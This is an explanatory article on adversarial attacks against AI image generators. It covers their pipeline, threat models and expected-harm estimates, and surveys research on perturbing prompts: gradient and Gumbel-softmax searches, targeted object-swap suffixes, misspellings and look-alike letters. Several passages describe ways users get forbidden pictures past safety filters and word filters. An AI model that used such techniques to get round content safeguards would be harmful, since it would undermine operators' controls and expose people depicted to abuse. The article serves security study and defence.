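# When adversarial attacks on image generators matter in practice

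## How image generators work and where an attacker can interfere

An image generator is a model or service that produces or edits pictures from a prompt (the user's text description of the picture), an input picture, or both. Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and OpenAI's DALL·E 2 brought the technology to a wide public in 2022. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people now make 4 billion pictures a week with the company's services.

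Researchers have found that small, deliberate changes to a prompt or an input picture can make a generator draw the wrong thing or something its operator forbids. They disagree about how much harm this does outside the laboratory, because a person usually looks at the picture before it is used. The harm depends largely on where in the process an attacker makes the change and who sees the result.

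### From request to picture

The process is easier to follow with a sample request from the tool page in OpenAI's *Image generation* documentation, which is for an image of a gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf.

A language model reads the request first. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a safety report from September 2026 (version 2.6 followed in November), describes a service that checks the request against its policies at this stage. A request that fails the check never reaches the image model. A language model also rewrites the prompt. The sample request doesn't say who wears the scarf, but the rewritten version puts it on the otter and describes both animals as "cute and friendly". So the image model works from a longer text than the user wrote, and the user may never read that text.

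Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* describes the same step for DALL·E 3, an older OpenAI model that Microsoft offered to its customers. Customers could not switch the rewriting off, and it could produce different versions of the same prompt. This probably makes attacks harder, because the rewriting may remove the typo or stray characters that an attack depends on. An attack that works on the model alone would then fail on the service.

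Next, a text encoder turns the prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text and guides the image generation. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2024) describes the steps for Stable Diffusion, which most attack research uses because anyone can download it. Stable Diffusion's encoder is CLIP, a model trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings.

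The drawing itself starts from random noise. A denoising network estimates the noise in the current image, the program removes some of it, and the cycle repeats many times. At each step the network makes two estimates, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and the program combines them:

guided estimate = empty + α × (prompted − empty), with α greater than 1

The factor α amplifies the difference the prompt makes. Since every step uses the same embedding, a distortion in it affects the image throughout generation. The steps work on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder then turns into pixels. Different starting noise produces a different cat and otter.

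Some newer systems generate images with a general language model. OpenAI built image generation into one in March 2025, having earlier used its separate DALL·E models (*Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card*, 2025). A model of this kind can produce a picture as a series of small units called tokens, predicting each one from the request and the tokens before it. A decoder then converts the tokens into pixels. Such a system may have no separate text encoder to attack. Older results may therefore not apply to it, because nearly all the prompt attacks surveyed in *Trustworthy Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) targeted the text encoder.

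Safety filters run before and after the picture is generated. In OpenAI's service, a monitoring model checks all the text and pictures that go into the image model, then checks the output before the user sees it. Someone who wants a forbidden picture therefore has to get the request past two checks and the result past a third. Someone who runs Stable Diffusion on their own computer can run it without the filters.

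### Where input pictures enter

A user can supply a picture to edit or to use as a reference for a style, a character or an object. The main guide in OpenAI's *Image generation* documentation covers both uses. The user can also add a mask to show which part of a photograph should change, and correct the result over several turns.

Stable Diffusion has an image encoder that compresses an input picture into numbers, much as the text encoder does with a prompt. Pixel changes too faint to see can shift these numbers considerably. *A Survey on Responsible Generative AI* (2024) describes a benign use of this weakness, in which people add such noise, called a protective perturbation, to their own photographs so that generators cannot edit them properly. An attacker could also hide noise in a picture that other people are likely to upload.

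Image generators can also take in text written by strangers. OpenAI lists shared prompts among the new features of Images 2.5, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* mentions that Images 2.0 can supplement its knowledge with live web search.

### What counts as an attack

An adversarial attack is an input that someone has designed to make a model behave in a way its user, its operator or another affected person does not want. The perturbation is the change to the input that is meant to cause this behavior. In a prompt, it may affect single characters, whole words or the entire sentence. In a picture, it is often a faint pattern across the pixels. Ordinary failures are not attacks. For example, Stable Diffusion has trouble with prompts that name several objects even when nobody is trying to make it fail.

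In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters and can calculate which change to the input will move the output furthest in the desired direction. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. *CAHS-Attack* (2025) points out that most existing attacks on Stable Diffusion assume white-box access, which real attackers often lack. Attackers can also fall between these two cases. *A Survey on Responsible Generative AI* describes attackers who cannot see inside the generator but develop their prompts on an open-source text encoder. If the generator uses the same encoder, they have white-box access to the part they need to design the attack.

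An untargeted attack succeeds if the picture differs from the request in any way. A targeted attack aims for a particular result, such as a dog when the user asked for a cat. Zhang, Hu and colleagues use "targeted" only for attacks that get past safeguards and produce forbidden content, while Zhang, Chen and colleagues also use it for attacks that swap one harmless object for another. The broader meaning is more useful because an attacker may want a specific wrong picture that the operator doesn't ban.

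Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts counted as successful. *DiSCO* (2026), which proposes a defence, defines it as the fraction of tested prompts whose pictures a classifier labels unsafe. Other definitions can give different numbers. Suppose an attacker tries 100 prompts and makes five pictures from each, and 20 of the prompts yield one forbidden picture apiece. The success rate is 20% if prompts are counted and 4% if pictures are counted. Neither figure measures whether the pictures would have hurt anyone.

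### The people involved

Six roles come up again and again in this subject:

- The user writes the request and receives the picture.
- The operator runs the service and sets its rules.
- An outside supplier provides a prompt or a picture that the user then puts into the generator.
- The owner of a picture made it or holds the rights to it, and may find that someone else is copying or editing it.
- The person depicted appears in the result, often without knowing about it.
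- The later viewer comes across the picture once it has left the user's hands, and has no idea what the prompt was.

The same person can be an attacker in one case and a victim in another. A user who wants a banned picture attacks the operator's safeguards, and the person depicted may be harmed. An owner who adds a protective perturbation to a photograph is technically attacking the user who wants to edit it. The attacker can also be an outside supplier. *RAt* (Kou, Pei and colleagues, 2024) studies a service that offers to improve people's prompts and secretly biases the pictures. A user submits "a smart phone" and gets back a longer prompt with the usual words about quality and style, some of which make one brand of phone more likely to appear. Each case needs its own threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what they want, know and can change, and whom the attack harms.

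### How this differs from attacking a classifier

Much of the theory of adversarial attacks comes from work on classifiers, models that assign an input to a category. An attack on a classifier is a small change to the input, within a fixed limit, that changes the label. Often the label goes straight to another machine. If a car's software mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, the car may act on the error before anyone sees it.

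A generator has no single correct answer to get wrong. The sample request would be just as well served by a picture in which the cat wears the scarf. Zhang, Chen and colleagues therefore define the worst attack by comparing whole collections of pictures. Given a prompt x, the attacker looks for an altered prompt x′ that solves

maximise D(pictures from x, pictures from x′), subject to d(x, x′) ≤ γ

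Here D is the distance between the two collections, d is the difference in meaning between the prompts, and γ is the largest difference allowed. Nobody has a good way to measure d, because meaning is hard to quantify. The random starting noise can also spoil a picture even when the prompt has not changed, so one bad picture is weak evidence of an attack. An experimenter has to compare many pictures from each prompt.

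The second difference is that someone normally looks at a generated picture before using it. This difference is only partial, because a modern service has classifiers inside it. If a safety filter mistakes a forbidden picture for a harmless one, the service delivers it, and the operator may never learn of the error. *UnsafeBench* (2024) tested such filters on adversarially perturbed pictures and found that conventional image classifiers still classified only 29% to 51% of them correctly. Filters built on larger models that handle both language and images did best. The monitor in OpenAI's current service also reasons about text and pictures together.

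### The noticing objection

The noticing objection is that an attack does little harm if the user sees the wrong picture and makes another. A user who asks for a cat and gets a dog may be irritated, but can see the mistake without any expertise and try again. OpenAI says the faster of its two current image models can return a low-quality picture in as little as six seconds, and its price calculator gives the output cost of a typical picture as about two and a half cents.

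The objection is stronger because people already discard generated pictures all the time. OpenAI warns that its models may have difficulty placing elements precisely or keeping a recurring character consistent. Users are used to checking the result and trying again, so an attack of this kind only adds to a failure rate they already tolerate. Users can also easily reject a picture that has changed dramatically, while a change too slight for them to mind is seldom worth the attacker's effort.

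The altered prompt can also reveal the attack. Zhang, Hu and colleagues count this among the field's main weaknesses, because most methods insert a nonsense word or rewrite the whole prompt, and a reader can easily spot either. Kou and colleagues rejected the most direct way of slanting a picture, replacing "phone" with "Android", because users would see the change and conclude that something was wrong with the service. Since people who study and build these attacks concede this, the objection looks like the right starting assumption for any attack that only spoils a user's picture.

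A viewer can catch a bad picture only if they know what the request was, can see the fault, and want it gone. Human studies and usage logs are needed to measure how reliably users see such faults. Users could miss the bias in the slanted phones, for example, because every picture shows a perfectly good phone and the bias appears only across many of them. A user who set out to get a forbidden picture won't want it gone. And when a program requests pictures through an operator's interface and publishes them automatically, there may be nobody looking.

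## Security analysis: what must be true for an attack to do harm

Harm depends partly on whether anybody looks at the picture. It also requires an attacker who wants the bad result, has no easier way to get it, and can get the altered prompt or picture into the generator. Security researchers worked out these conditions for classifiers, and most of them also apply to image generators.

### What the attacker wants and can change

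In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) reviewed more than fifty papers on defending classifiers. Nearly all of the papers studied much the same attack, in which the attacker receives a random picture, may change its pixels only within a small limit, and succeeds if the label changes. Gilmer and colleagues could not find a real product whose attackers would be restricted in these ways.

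A security analysis can start from the attacker. It should establish whether they want one particular error or any error, how much they know about the model, how often they can query it, what they are free to change, and whether they must start from an existing input. The order in which attacker and defender act also matters. A defender who has already seen an attack can train the model against it, while a defence released first has to survive attacks designed afterwards. The operator of an online image service can update its filters at any time, but the owner of a protected photograph can't update copies that other people have saved, and anyone with a copy can keep trying to break the protection for years.

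On the attacker's freedom of action, Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five kinds of permitted input:

- An indistinguishable perturbation changes an existing input so little that no human could detect it.
- A content-preserving perturbation can be obvious, provided the input still shows the same thing. People who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match may crop or re-film the video to get it past copyright detectors.
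- A non-suspicious input can be entirely new, but it has to look or sound genuine to a person. An example is a voicemail that hides a command to a voice assistant.
- A content-constrained input can take any form that still delivers its content. A spam email must still advertise something.
- An unconstrained input can be anything at all. A thief trying to get past a stolen phone's face recognition doesn't have to convince anyone else.

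They found plausible examples of every kind except the indistinguishable perturbation. Attackers may well prefer a change nobody can see, since it takes longer to discover, but they will use a visible one if they have to. The boxing example also counts against the objection that people would notice the change, because the viewers are on the attacker's side and don't mind the cropping they notice.

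A user who wants a forbidden picture can use a gibberish prompt, because nobody else needs to find it convincing and only the finished picture has to show the forbidden content. Odd wording could give away an attack on an unsuspecting user, but it doesn't hinder this attacker. An outsider who publishes a prompt for others to copy needs it to look normal, but can write it from scratch. The standard setup, in which the attacker starts with a fixed input and changes it imperceptibly, fits best where people add protective perturbations to their own photographs and want visitors to see them unchanged. Even they might accept some visible grain if it protected the picture better.

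### Whether there is an easier way

Gilmer and colleagues also ask whether the attacker could reach the same goal without fooling the model. Their best-known example is the stop sign. Researchers had shown that carefully designed stickers could make a car's software misread one, but knocking the sign over is easier, requires no knowledge of machine learning and works on every model. Similarly, a driver who altered a licence plate so that a traffic camera misread it might only trigger a human review, so a spray that spoils the photograph would be a better choice.

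An attacker can leave the input unchanged and wait for the model to make a mistake. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack, after the set of ordinary examples researchers use to measure a model's errors. It works against any model that is sometimes wrong, so a defence that makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs helps this attacker, even if it stops small perturbations.

Tests on a model that reads handwritten digits showed how little the usual tests can prove. The model's defence had held up against small pixel changes despite many attempts to break it. But when researchers changed background pixels freely and left the digit readable, the model failed every time. Drawing random lines across the picture also caused errors, after a median of six tries.

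Several attacks on image generators are less of a concern when the attacker has an easier way to get the same result. An outsider who can change a user's prompt on its way to the generator could replace the whole prompt, or the finished picture, without designing a perturbation. A person who wants a forbidden picture can run Stable Diffusion at home without filters, so attacking a hosted service makes sense only if the service offers something more, such as better pictures or no need for a powerful computer. Someone who wants a misleading picture of a flood may not need an attack, because an ordinary prompt could produce it. The slanted prompts that Kou and colleagues studied are a stronger case, because a supplier who wants to promote a phone without the user knowing can't do so openly.

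Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, disagreed with part of this reasoning. He argued that for security the number of errors often matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models. His objection is fair, because a phrase that reliably produces a chosen wrong picture gives an attacker control over the generator, while a generator that spoils one picture in ten at random is only a nuisance.

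This kind of argument can show that an attack makes little sense for a particular goal, but not how often people attack. Gilmer and colleagues describe their own scenarios as sketches. Their failure in 2018 to find a use for invisible changes is also weak evidence about image generators, which hardly anyone outside research used at the time.

### What attackers do in practice

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for attacks on a working product. The gradient in the title is the calculation behind a white-box attack. A security company gave them records from its detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites that steal passwords. The detector uses image classifiers to recognise company logos and login forms.

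In July 2022 the detector was unsure about 9,174 pages imitating the most commonly targeted sites. The researchers went through about half of these before finding 100 that might be adversarial examples. Attackers had simply blurred or cropped logos, restyled company names or left them out. These methods are decades old and don't require any knowledge of the classifier.

Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out the use of gradients, because they can't tell from a finished page how somebody designed it. In the slides for a 2023 talk, they asked whether real attackers compute gradients and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)". They also looked only at pages that had left the detector unsure, so they would have missed any adversarial page good enough to make the detector confidently wrong.

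Their description of spam detection at Facebook, which came from a co-author at its parent company Meta, explains why an attack on a model can fail against a service. The system looks for automated behavior, then fake or stolen accounts, then activity unlike that of normal users. It classifies the content itself only after these checks, and most research targets that step. Blocked users typically can't tell which layer caught them, so they don't know what to change. An image service with accounts, payments and usage limits can put similar obstacles in front of its filters.

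The usual measure of an attack's effort, the number of queries, can also mislead because it leaves out time. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors. The winners used only 320 queries but finished on the last of the contest's 42 days, partly because they waited to see how their rivals did. One person working alone needed 608 queries and finished on day 12. A real criminal would probably have preferred the second attack because it finished a month earlier, even though it took more queries.

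Researchers seldom consider such costs. Of 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, Apruzzese and colleagues identified 88 on attacks against machine learning or defences against them. Only 20% of the 88 included experiments on real systems, 63% used image data and 27% never mentioned economics. According to the slides, only three gave a cost in dollars. These figures describe what researchers study rather than what attackers do, but they help explain why we can learn so little about practical harm from laboratory results.

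Nicholas Carlini, then a researcher at Google, made a similar complaint in a set of slides, *Adversarial attacks that matter*. He graded attack papers on whether they had new ideas, a real system and a realistic threat model, and several early papers passed only on new ideas. He suggested content filters as a better target, because their attackers can make few queries and know neither the model nor how the system prepares images for it. A user facing the filters of a hosted image generator is in roughly the same position.

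The phishing evidence suggests that most people who want a forbidden picture from an image generator will reword the request by hand and try again. They have little reason to optimise a perturbation unless rewording stops working.

### Who has the access an attack needs

An attacker with a good reason to attack may still lack access to the model. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asking what an outsider could see, change or query in the systems these people built.

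Only 4.1% of participants reported enough outside access for a white-box attack at the time of use, while 34.6% reported enough for an attack that doesn't require access to the model itself. Limits on queries ruled out many of the remaining attacks. More than a third of participants allowed outsiders no queries, about 16% allowed fewer than 100, and another 16% set no limit. Fewer than 5% allowed between 100 and 1,000, the range needed by eight of the black-box attacks that Grosse and colleagues compared.

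These percentages don't apply directly to image generators. More than half of the participants worked with inputs of at most about 1,000 numbers, while even a small color picture contains hundreds of thousands. Public image generators are also unusually open to outsiders, who can use them as hosted services or download them. The survey relied on what participants said about their own systems in 2023, and Grosse and colleagues warn that the real threat may be higher. It measured the opportunity for attacks, and an open system may go years without anyone attacking it.

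The 2025 edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists four goals for attacks on generative AI. An attacker may try to make the system unavailable, make it produce output that serves the attacker, extract private information, or get around restrictions on what the system will make. NIST calls the last goal misuse enablement, and it is the goal of a user who wants a forbidden picture. An outsider who supplies a poisoned prompt or input picture is usually trying to control the output.

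The taxonomy also separates the powers an attacker might have. Query access lets an attacker send requests, and resource control lets an attacker change material the model reads, such as a web page or a document. Other attackers control some of the training data or the model itself. An outsider who writes a page that the generator looks up can influence a picture without using the generator.

Vassilev and colleagues leave out unintentional failures, such as ordinary inaccuracy. This makes sense for a list of attacks, but a viewer misled by a false picture suffers the same harm whether or not anyone intended it. They also don't recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on the use. A taxonomy can help people avoid overlooking a kind of attack, but it doesn't show which kinds are common.

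### Six cases

The answers for image generators vary greatly by case. The table shows who would see a bad picture, who would suffer from it, and whether the noticing objection applies.

| Case | Who sees the picture | Who is harmed | Does the noticing objection apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user seeks forbidden content | The user, then anyone they share it with | The person depicted, later viewers, the operator | No. The user wants the picture. |
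| An outsider alters a user's prompt | The user, then any later viewers | The user; with a hidden bias, also later viewers and competitors | Yes for an obvious error, much less for a hidden bias |
| An outsider supplies a harmful input picture | The user who uploads it, then any later viewers | The user, and anyone the result offends, misleads or depicts | Yes if the user can see the fault and has another picture to use |
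| An owner perturbs their own picture | The person trying to copy or edit it | That person if the protection works, the owner if it fails | It works against the owner, because a copier who notices can try again |
| There is no attacker and an ordinary prompt goes wrong | The user, then any later viewers | The user, later viewers, anyone shown falsely | Yes for visible faults, as with an attack |
| Nobody checks the output before it is used | Later viewers only | Later viewers, the person depicted, the business that published it | No. The harm may occur before anyone notices. |

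The noticing objection fails completely in the first and last rows. The case in the last row can also occur together with any of the others, because a shop that generates product pictures automatically could use an altered prompt, a harmful input picture or an ordinary prompt that fails.

When someone perturbs a photograph to protect it from AI editing, the attack's target is whoever tries to edit it. That person may be a harasser making a fake nude or a teacher preparing a slide, and the perturbation interferes with both. Either can notice that the edit has failed and switch to another generator, so the quick retry that protects users from most attacks weakens this protection.

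The fifth row is useful as a comparison. If ordinary prompts already produce the same bad picture regularly, an attack that produces it slightly more often adds little harm. To add much harm, the attack must produce a picture that ordinary prompts rarely would, or produce it when the attacker chooses.

### Expected harm as a product

Security researchers commonly estimate risk by multiplying the likelihood of an attack by the damage it would do. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend this approach, and Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, use a similar formula. For image generators it helps to split the likelihood into three parts:

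expected harm per request = reach × success × use × damage

Reach is the chance that the attack gets into the prompt or input picture. Success is the chance that it then produces the bad picture. Use is the chance that someone then uses the picture without correcting it, and damage is the average harm when they do. If any factor is close to zero, so is the expected harm. A success rate measured in an experiment gives only the second factor.

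Suppose an attack reaches 1 in every 1,000 prompts and works 60% of the time. Out of 100,000 prompts, it reaches 100 and produces 60 bad pictures. If nobody checks the pictures, all 60 bad ones are used. If people check them and correct 95% of the bad ones, only 3 are used uncorrected. Checking reduces the harm twentyfold, although the generator is no more secure.

Remaking the 57 corrected pictures would cost about $1.40 in total, at the two and a half cents per picture mentioned earlier, and would take some of the users' time. The noticing objection is therefore quite convincing here, if the 95% is realistic.

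Ordinary failures may do more harm than the attack. If 10% of the 100,000 requests failed without any attack, and people corrected 95% of those pictures as well, they would still use about 500 bad ones. The 3 from the attack would be hard to find among them. To do as much harm in total, each attacked picture would have to be about 170 times as damaging as an ordinary failure. This is unlikely if the attack replaces a cat with a dog, but quite possible if it produces a sexual image of a real person.

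Even a small rate can also mean many pictures on a large service. At 4 billion pictures a week, 3 in 100,000 would be 120,000 pictures. There is no evidence that any attack reaches 1 in 1,000 prompts on such a service, but reach is the hardest of the four factors to estimate. Experiments can measure success, but incident records don't include hidden attacks that nobody reports.

The product differs for each row of the table. A user who seeks forbidden content controls the prompt, so for that user reach is certain and use is almost certain. The harm depends on success, damage and how many people try. For a protected photograph, success prevents harm to the owner, so a low success rate is bad.

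Raff and colleagues use this kind of calculation to decide whether a defence is worth having. Hardening a model usually makes it less accurate on ordinary inputs, so all users get worse results in exchange for protection against a few attacks. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time, 1% of its inputs are attacks, and an error does the same harm whether or not an attacker caused it. The hardened model must be right at least 94.05% of the time to be worth using, even before counting the cost of training it.

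If only 1 in 1,000 inputs is an attack, the acceptable loss under the same formula is less than a tenth of a percentage point. If each successful attack did 100 times as much damage as an ordinary error, the acceptable loss would rise to nearly nine points. The decision therefore depends on the damage at least as much as on the attack's success rate. Raff and colleagues used their own judgement to assign the values for different kinds of attack, so their general advice against hardening is only as reliable as those estimates. But the advice seems sensible for a service that can check its output instead.

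### When the factors depend on one another

The multiplication is valid only if each factor describes the same attack under the same conditions. Combining a success rate from one experiment with a correction rate from another can give a badly wrong answer.

An attack's success rate is often linked to the chance that users keep the bad pictures it produces. Suppose the attack in the example, with its 60% success rate and 95% correction rate, replaces the main object in the picture, which users easily spot. A subtler attack might succeed only 30% of the time, with users correcting only 20% of the results. Out of the same 100 prompts, it would leave 24 bad pictures in use instead of 3, and so do eight times as much harm despite its lower success rate.

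Retrying also changes the figures, and it can help either the victim or the attacker. If the bad wording remains in the prompt, a user who tries again faces the same attack. If the attack succeeds 60% of the time and each try is independent, more than one user in five would get three bad pictures in a row, and some of them would give up or settle for what they had. Retrying also helps a user seeking forbidden content. If each picture has a 4% chance of getting through, 50 independent tries give an 87% chance of at least one success, unless the operator blocks the account first.

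Several filters may offer less protection than their number suggests. If two filters each miss 10% of forbidden requests and their misses are independent, only 1% of those requests get past both. But two filters built on the same encoder may miss the same requests, and then up to 10% could get through.

Attackers also choose their targets. They can look for automated services where nobody checks the output, which makes a faulty picture more likely to be used, and for victims whom a false picture would hurt badly, which increases the damage. An average over all requests would then understate the harm. But people may check more carefully when a mistake would be expensive. An advertising agency will probably examine a picture for a national campaign more closely than a student examines one for a class presentation.

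The average can also hide how much the harm varies from one image to another. One fake picture of a bank on fire, shared at the right moment, could do more harm than thousands of spoiled pictures of cats.

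## Experiments that alter the prompt

Success is easier to measure in a laboratory than the other three factors in expected harm. Researchers take an ordinary prompt, change a few letters or words, and count how often the generator draws the wrong thing. They have reported success rates as high as 91%. But random changes sometimes succeed nearly as often, and many of the altered prompts would look strange to anyone who read them.

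### What the attacker searches for

The attacker needs a small change to the prompt that greatly alters the result. They can measure the effect by comparing either the text encoder's embeddings of the two prompts or the pictures generated from them. Comparing embeddings is much faster because it doesn't require generating pictures. But Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image Diffusion Models against Real-world Attacks* that, for the same loss of similarity between the two prompts, the pictures matched the original prompt less well when the search targeted the image generation stage than when it targeted only the encoder. A search that compared sets of pictures also found more damaging changes than one that relied on a single picture, whose faults may come from the random starting noise.

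A targeted attack also needs a destination. Shahgir, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Asymmetric Bias in Text-to-Image Generation with Adversarial Attacks*, wanted Stable Diffusion to replace one object with another, such as a backpack in a forest with a cabin. They left the request as it was and added a short suffix. Their program looked for the altered prompt x′ with the highest value of

score(x′) = similarity(x′, target prompt) − similarity(x′, original prompt)

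Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as the angle grows. The score rises as the prompt becomes more similar to the cabin and less similar to the backpack. Without the cabin as a target, the attack is untargeted and succeeds with any picture that lacks the backpack.

In *Misalignment Attack on Text-to-Image Models via Text Embedding Optimization and Inversion*, Du, Liu and Zhou (2025) chose a picture, then looked for a prompt that described something else but would make Stable Diffusion reproduce that picture.

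### Searching among words

An attacker who alters a photograph can make a pixel slightly brighter, check whether this helps, and continue in the same direction. Words can't be changed in such small steps, because the vocabulary has nothing halfway between "cat" and "dog". The attacker therefore can't directly apply a gradient, which shows which small change would help most. There are also too many combinations to try them all. CLIP's text encoder has about 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so there are about 3 × 10²³ possible five-token suffixes.

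Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Diffusion is Unstable*, got round this problem with a method called the Gumbel-softmax. For each position in the prompt that may change, the program keeps a score for every word in the vocabulary. It adds random noise to the scores and converts them into weights:

weight of word i = exp((sᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) ÷ Σⱼ exp((sⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

Here sᵢ is the word's score, gᵢ is the noise, and τ is a temperature that controls how evenly the weights are spread. The program then gives the generator a blend of all the words' embeddings, mixed in proportion to their weights. Since a weight can change by a tiny amount, the program can use the gradient again.

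Suppose there are only two candidate words, and their scores after noise is added are 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, their weights are 73% and 27%, and the generator receives a mixture that doesn't correspond to any real word. At a temperature of 0.1, the leading word has 99.995% of the weight, so the mixture is practically that word.

In each round, Stable Diffusion draws a picture from the blended prompt, and a classifier built on CLIP checks whether the requested object is still there. The program adjusts the scores to make the classifier less confident about that object and more confident about some other one. It leaves the noun for the object in place. It also penalizes words that a language model rates as unlikely in context, and it penalizes drift from the original meaning. After the search, the program samples complete prompts from the learned weights and tests them.

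Du, Liu and Zhou adjusted the embeddings freely but repeatedly replaced each one with the embedding of the nearest permitted token. Shahgir and colleagues used the gradient only to shortlist tokens, then tested random combinations from the shortlist. All of these methods require white-box access, at least to the text encoder.

Gao and colleagues needed only to submit prompts and look at the pictures. Their program deletes each word in turn to find which ones affect the pictures most. It then tries several small spelling changes in those words and keeps the most damaging one.

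### Extra words and wrong words

Du, Li and colleagues tested their method on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. It succeeded on 91.1% of short prompts ("A photo of" followed by the category's name) and 81.2% of longer descriptions written by GPT-4.

Random changes succeeded on 79.2% of the short prompts and 41.4% of the long ones. The search added only 12 percentage points on short prompts but nearly doubled the success rate on long ones. A short prompt gives the generator little information, so almost any extra noun can compete with the requested object. A long description usually contains several clues to the same object, so an attacker has to find the words that matter.

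All four figures may overstate how often a person would call the picture wrong. The same classifier guided the search and judged the results, so it may have counted some correct pictures as wrong. The program could also test many candidate prompts for each category and may have needed only one that worked. The researchers give no failure rate for the unaltered prompts, some of which Stable Diffusion also gets wrong. Without the penalties, the success rate on long prompts rose to 91.3%, but the average similarity between the altered prompts and the originals fell from 0.84 to 0.37.

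The researchers also studied why an extra word does so much damage. Stable Diffusion sets the outlines of a picture in the early steps, and some objects take shape faster than others. When a prompt combined a mountain and a peafowl, the peafowl dominated the outline and almost nothing of the mountain remained.

Objects with similar outlines can merge. A prompt for a salmon and a feather produced a feather in the shape of a salmon. To test whether the similar outlines caused this, Du, Li and colleagues let the model draw a salmon for the first few steps and then switched the prompt to a feather. The feather formed from the salmon's outline, but when they switched to a magician instead, no magician appeared.

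Some words have two meanings, and adding to the prompt can switch which one the model depicts. Adding a ball to a request for a bat made the model produce a baseball bat instead of the animal. A word's position can also matter. In a long description of clogs, replacing "footwear" near the beginning with "pistol" produced a pistol, but replacing "Dutch" near the end with "pistol" still produced clogs.

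Not all of these are clearly attacks. Most people who read "a bat and a ball" would think of baseball too. A prompt for a salmon and a feather includes two objects, and Stable Diffusion often gets such prompts wrong anyway. The experiments therefore partly measure a weakness that users can run into by accident.

### Swapping one object for another

Targeted attacks succeed less often because the attacker needs one particular wrong picture. Shahgir and colleagues' suffixes worked in 26.4% of attempts on 100 hand-written pairs of prompts and 18.9% on 1,000 pairs they generated from photo captions. An attempt counted as a success if an automated judge labelled most of its five pictures as matching the target. Three volunteers labelled 200 of the pictures, and the automated labels matched their majority label 86% of the time.

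Success depended heavily on the direction of the swap. Attacks turned a horse in a lake into a swan and a fish in an aquarium into a turtle, each in 90% of attempts, but both reverse swaps failed. The researchers expected attacks to work better when the target was the more natural sentence, but they found almost no connection.

Two other measurements did help predict success. One was how often Stable Diffusion drew the target correctly when simply asked for it. The other was what the model tended to draw when the noun was missing, as in "a ___ swimming in an aquarium". Attacks were easier when the target was closer to this default than the original object was. They succeeded 60% of the time when the model drew the target reliably and the target was also closer to the default, and under 5% of the time when neither was true. These figures come from only 27 and 19 pairs, and the gap was smaller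 in the larger set, at 35% against 9%.

An attacker can therefore predict fairly well which swaps will work, but can't choose which ones do. Someone who wants a particular false picture may need a hard swap, while someone who only wants a demonstration can pick an easy one, so a few striking examples are weak evidence of how often swaps work on average.

The suffixes also tended to contain the name of the target object. When Shahgir and colleagues banned that word, the program found synonyms or assembled the word from smaller pieces. Many of their attacks therefore amount to adding "cabin" and a few distracting words to the prompt. This helps in studying the model's biases, which was their main aim, but a user who read the suffix would almost certainly notice it. An outsider would need a less obvious change. In *RIATIG*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) searched for targeted prompts that read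 naturally. They used a genetic method, which keeps the best candidates from each round and recombines them, and considered both how reliably the prompts worked and how inconspicuous they were.

Du, Liu and Zhou's embedding method reproduced an everyday photograph closely enough with 57.9% of prompts when they generated one picture, and with 77.2% when any one of four pictures could count. If every picture had an independent 57.9% chance, four tries would have succeeded about 97% of the time, so some prompts probably work almost every time and others hardly ever. A user who had received one of the reliable prompts would gain little by generating another picture and would have to change the wording to get a different result.

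These prompts can also be conspicuous. The researchers kept part of each prompt fixed because an unrestricted search produced text that was hard to interpret. Even so, they acknowledge that the results are sometimes ungrammatical and suggest checking prompts for odd language as a defence. They left black-box attacks for future work. They also used the method to get past word filters, in which case the attacker is usually the user.

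### Misspellings and look-alike letters

Gao and colleagues objected that earlier attacks changed prompts in ways that seldom happen in real life. They used only three kinds of mistake that people might make: typing errors, letters replaced by similar-looking ones, and words that sound like the intended word. They took 100 prompts from each of four collections. The prompts averaged about ten words. The typing errors and look-alikes changed one to three characters, and the sound-alikes changed four to six.

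Three people then rated how well the pictures made before and after the change matched the original request. Depending on the collection and the type of mistake, the match became clearly worse for 70% to 86% of prompts. The lowest rates, 70% to 77%, were for DiffusionDB, a collection of 14 million prompts for image generators. These human ratings are stronger evidence than a classifier's output. However, the researchers left out prompts whose pictures matched clearly better after the change, which would make the rates slightly higher.

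People could make these mistakes, but they aren't a sample of the mistakes people do make, because the program chose each one for doing more damage than the alternatives it had tried. When the researchers altered important words by hand, many of the prompts still gave correct pictures. The search also took about 43 minutes per prompt on a high-end graphics processor. It's hard to see why anyone would use that much computing time to put a typo into someone else's request for a simple picture, such as a red ball.

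Replacing a letter in a prompt with a lookalike from another script can change a picture without spoiling it. In *The Biased Artist* (2022), Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting replaced Latin letters with almost identical characters from scripts such as Greek and Cyrillic. The word looked the same to a reader, but the encoder received a different character, and the pictures took on features of the culture associated with its script. People seem unlikely to notice a single letter that looks right on the screen, although Kou and colleagues list this among early attacks whose results people can easily detect. Software can easily detect the replacement because the two letters have different codes, and a service could restore the Latin one before the prompt reaches the encoder.

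### The worst change and the typical change

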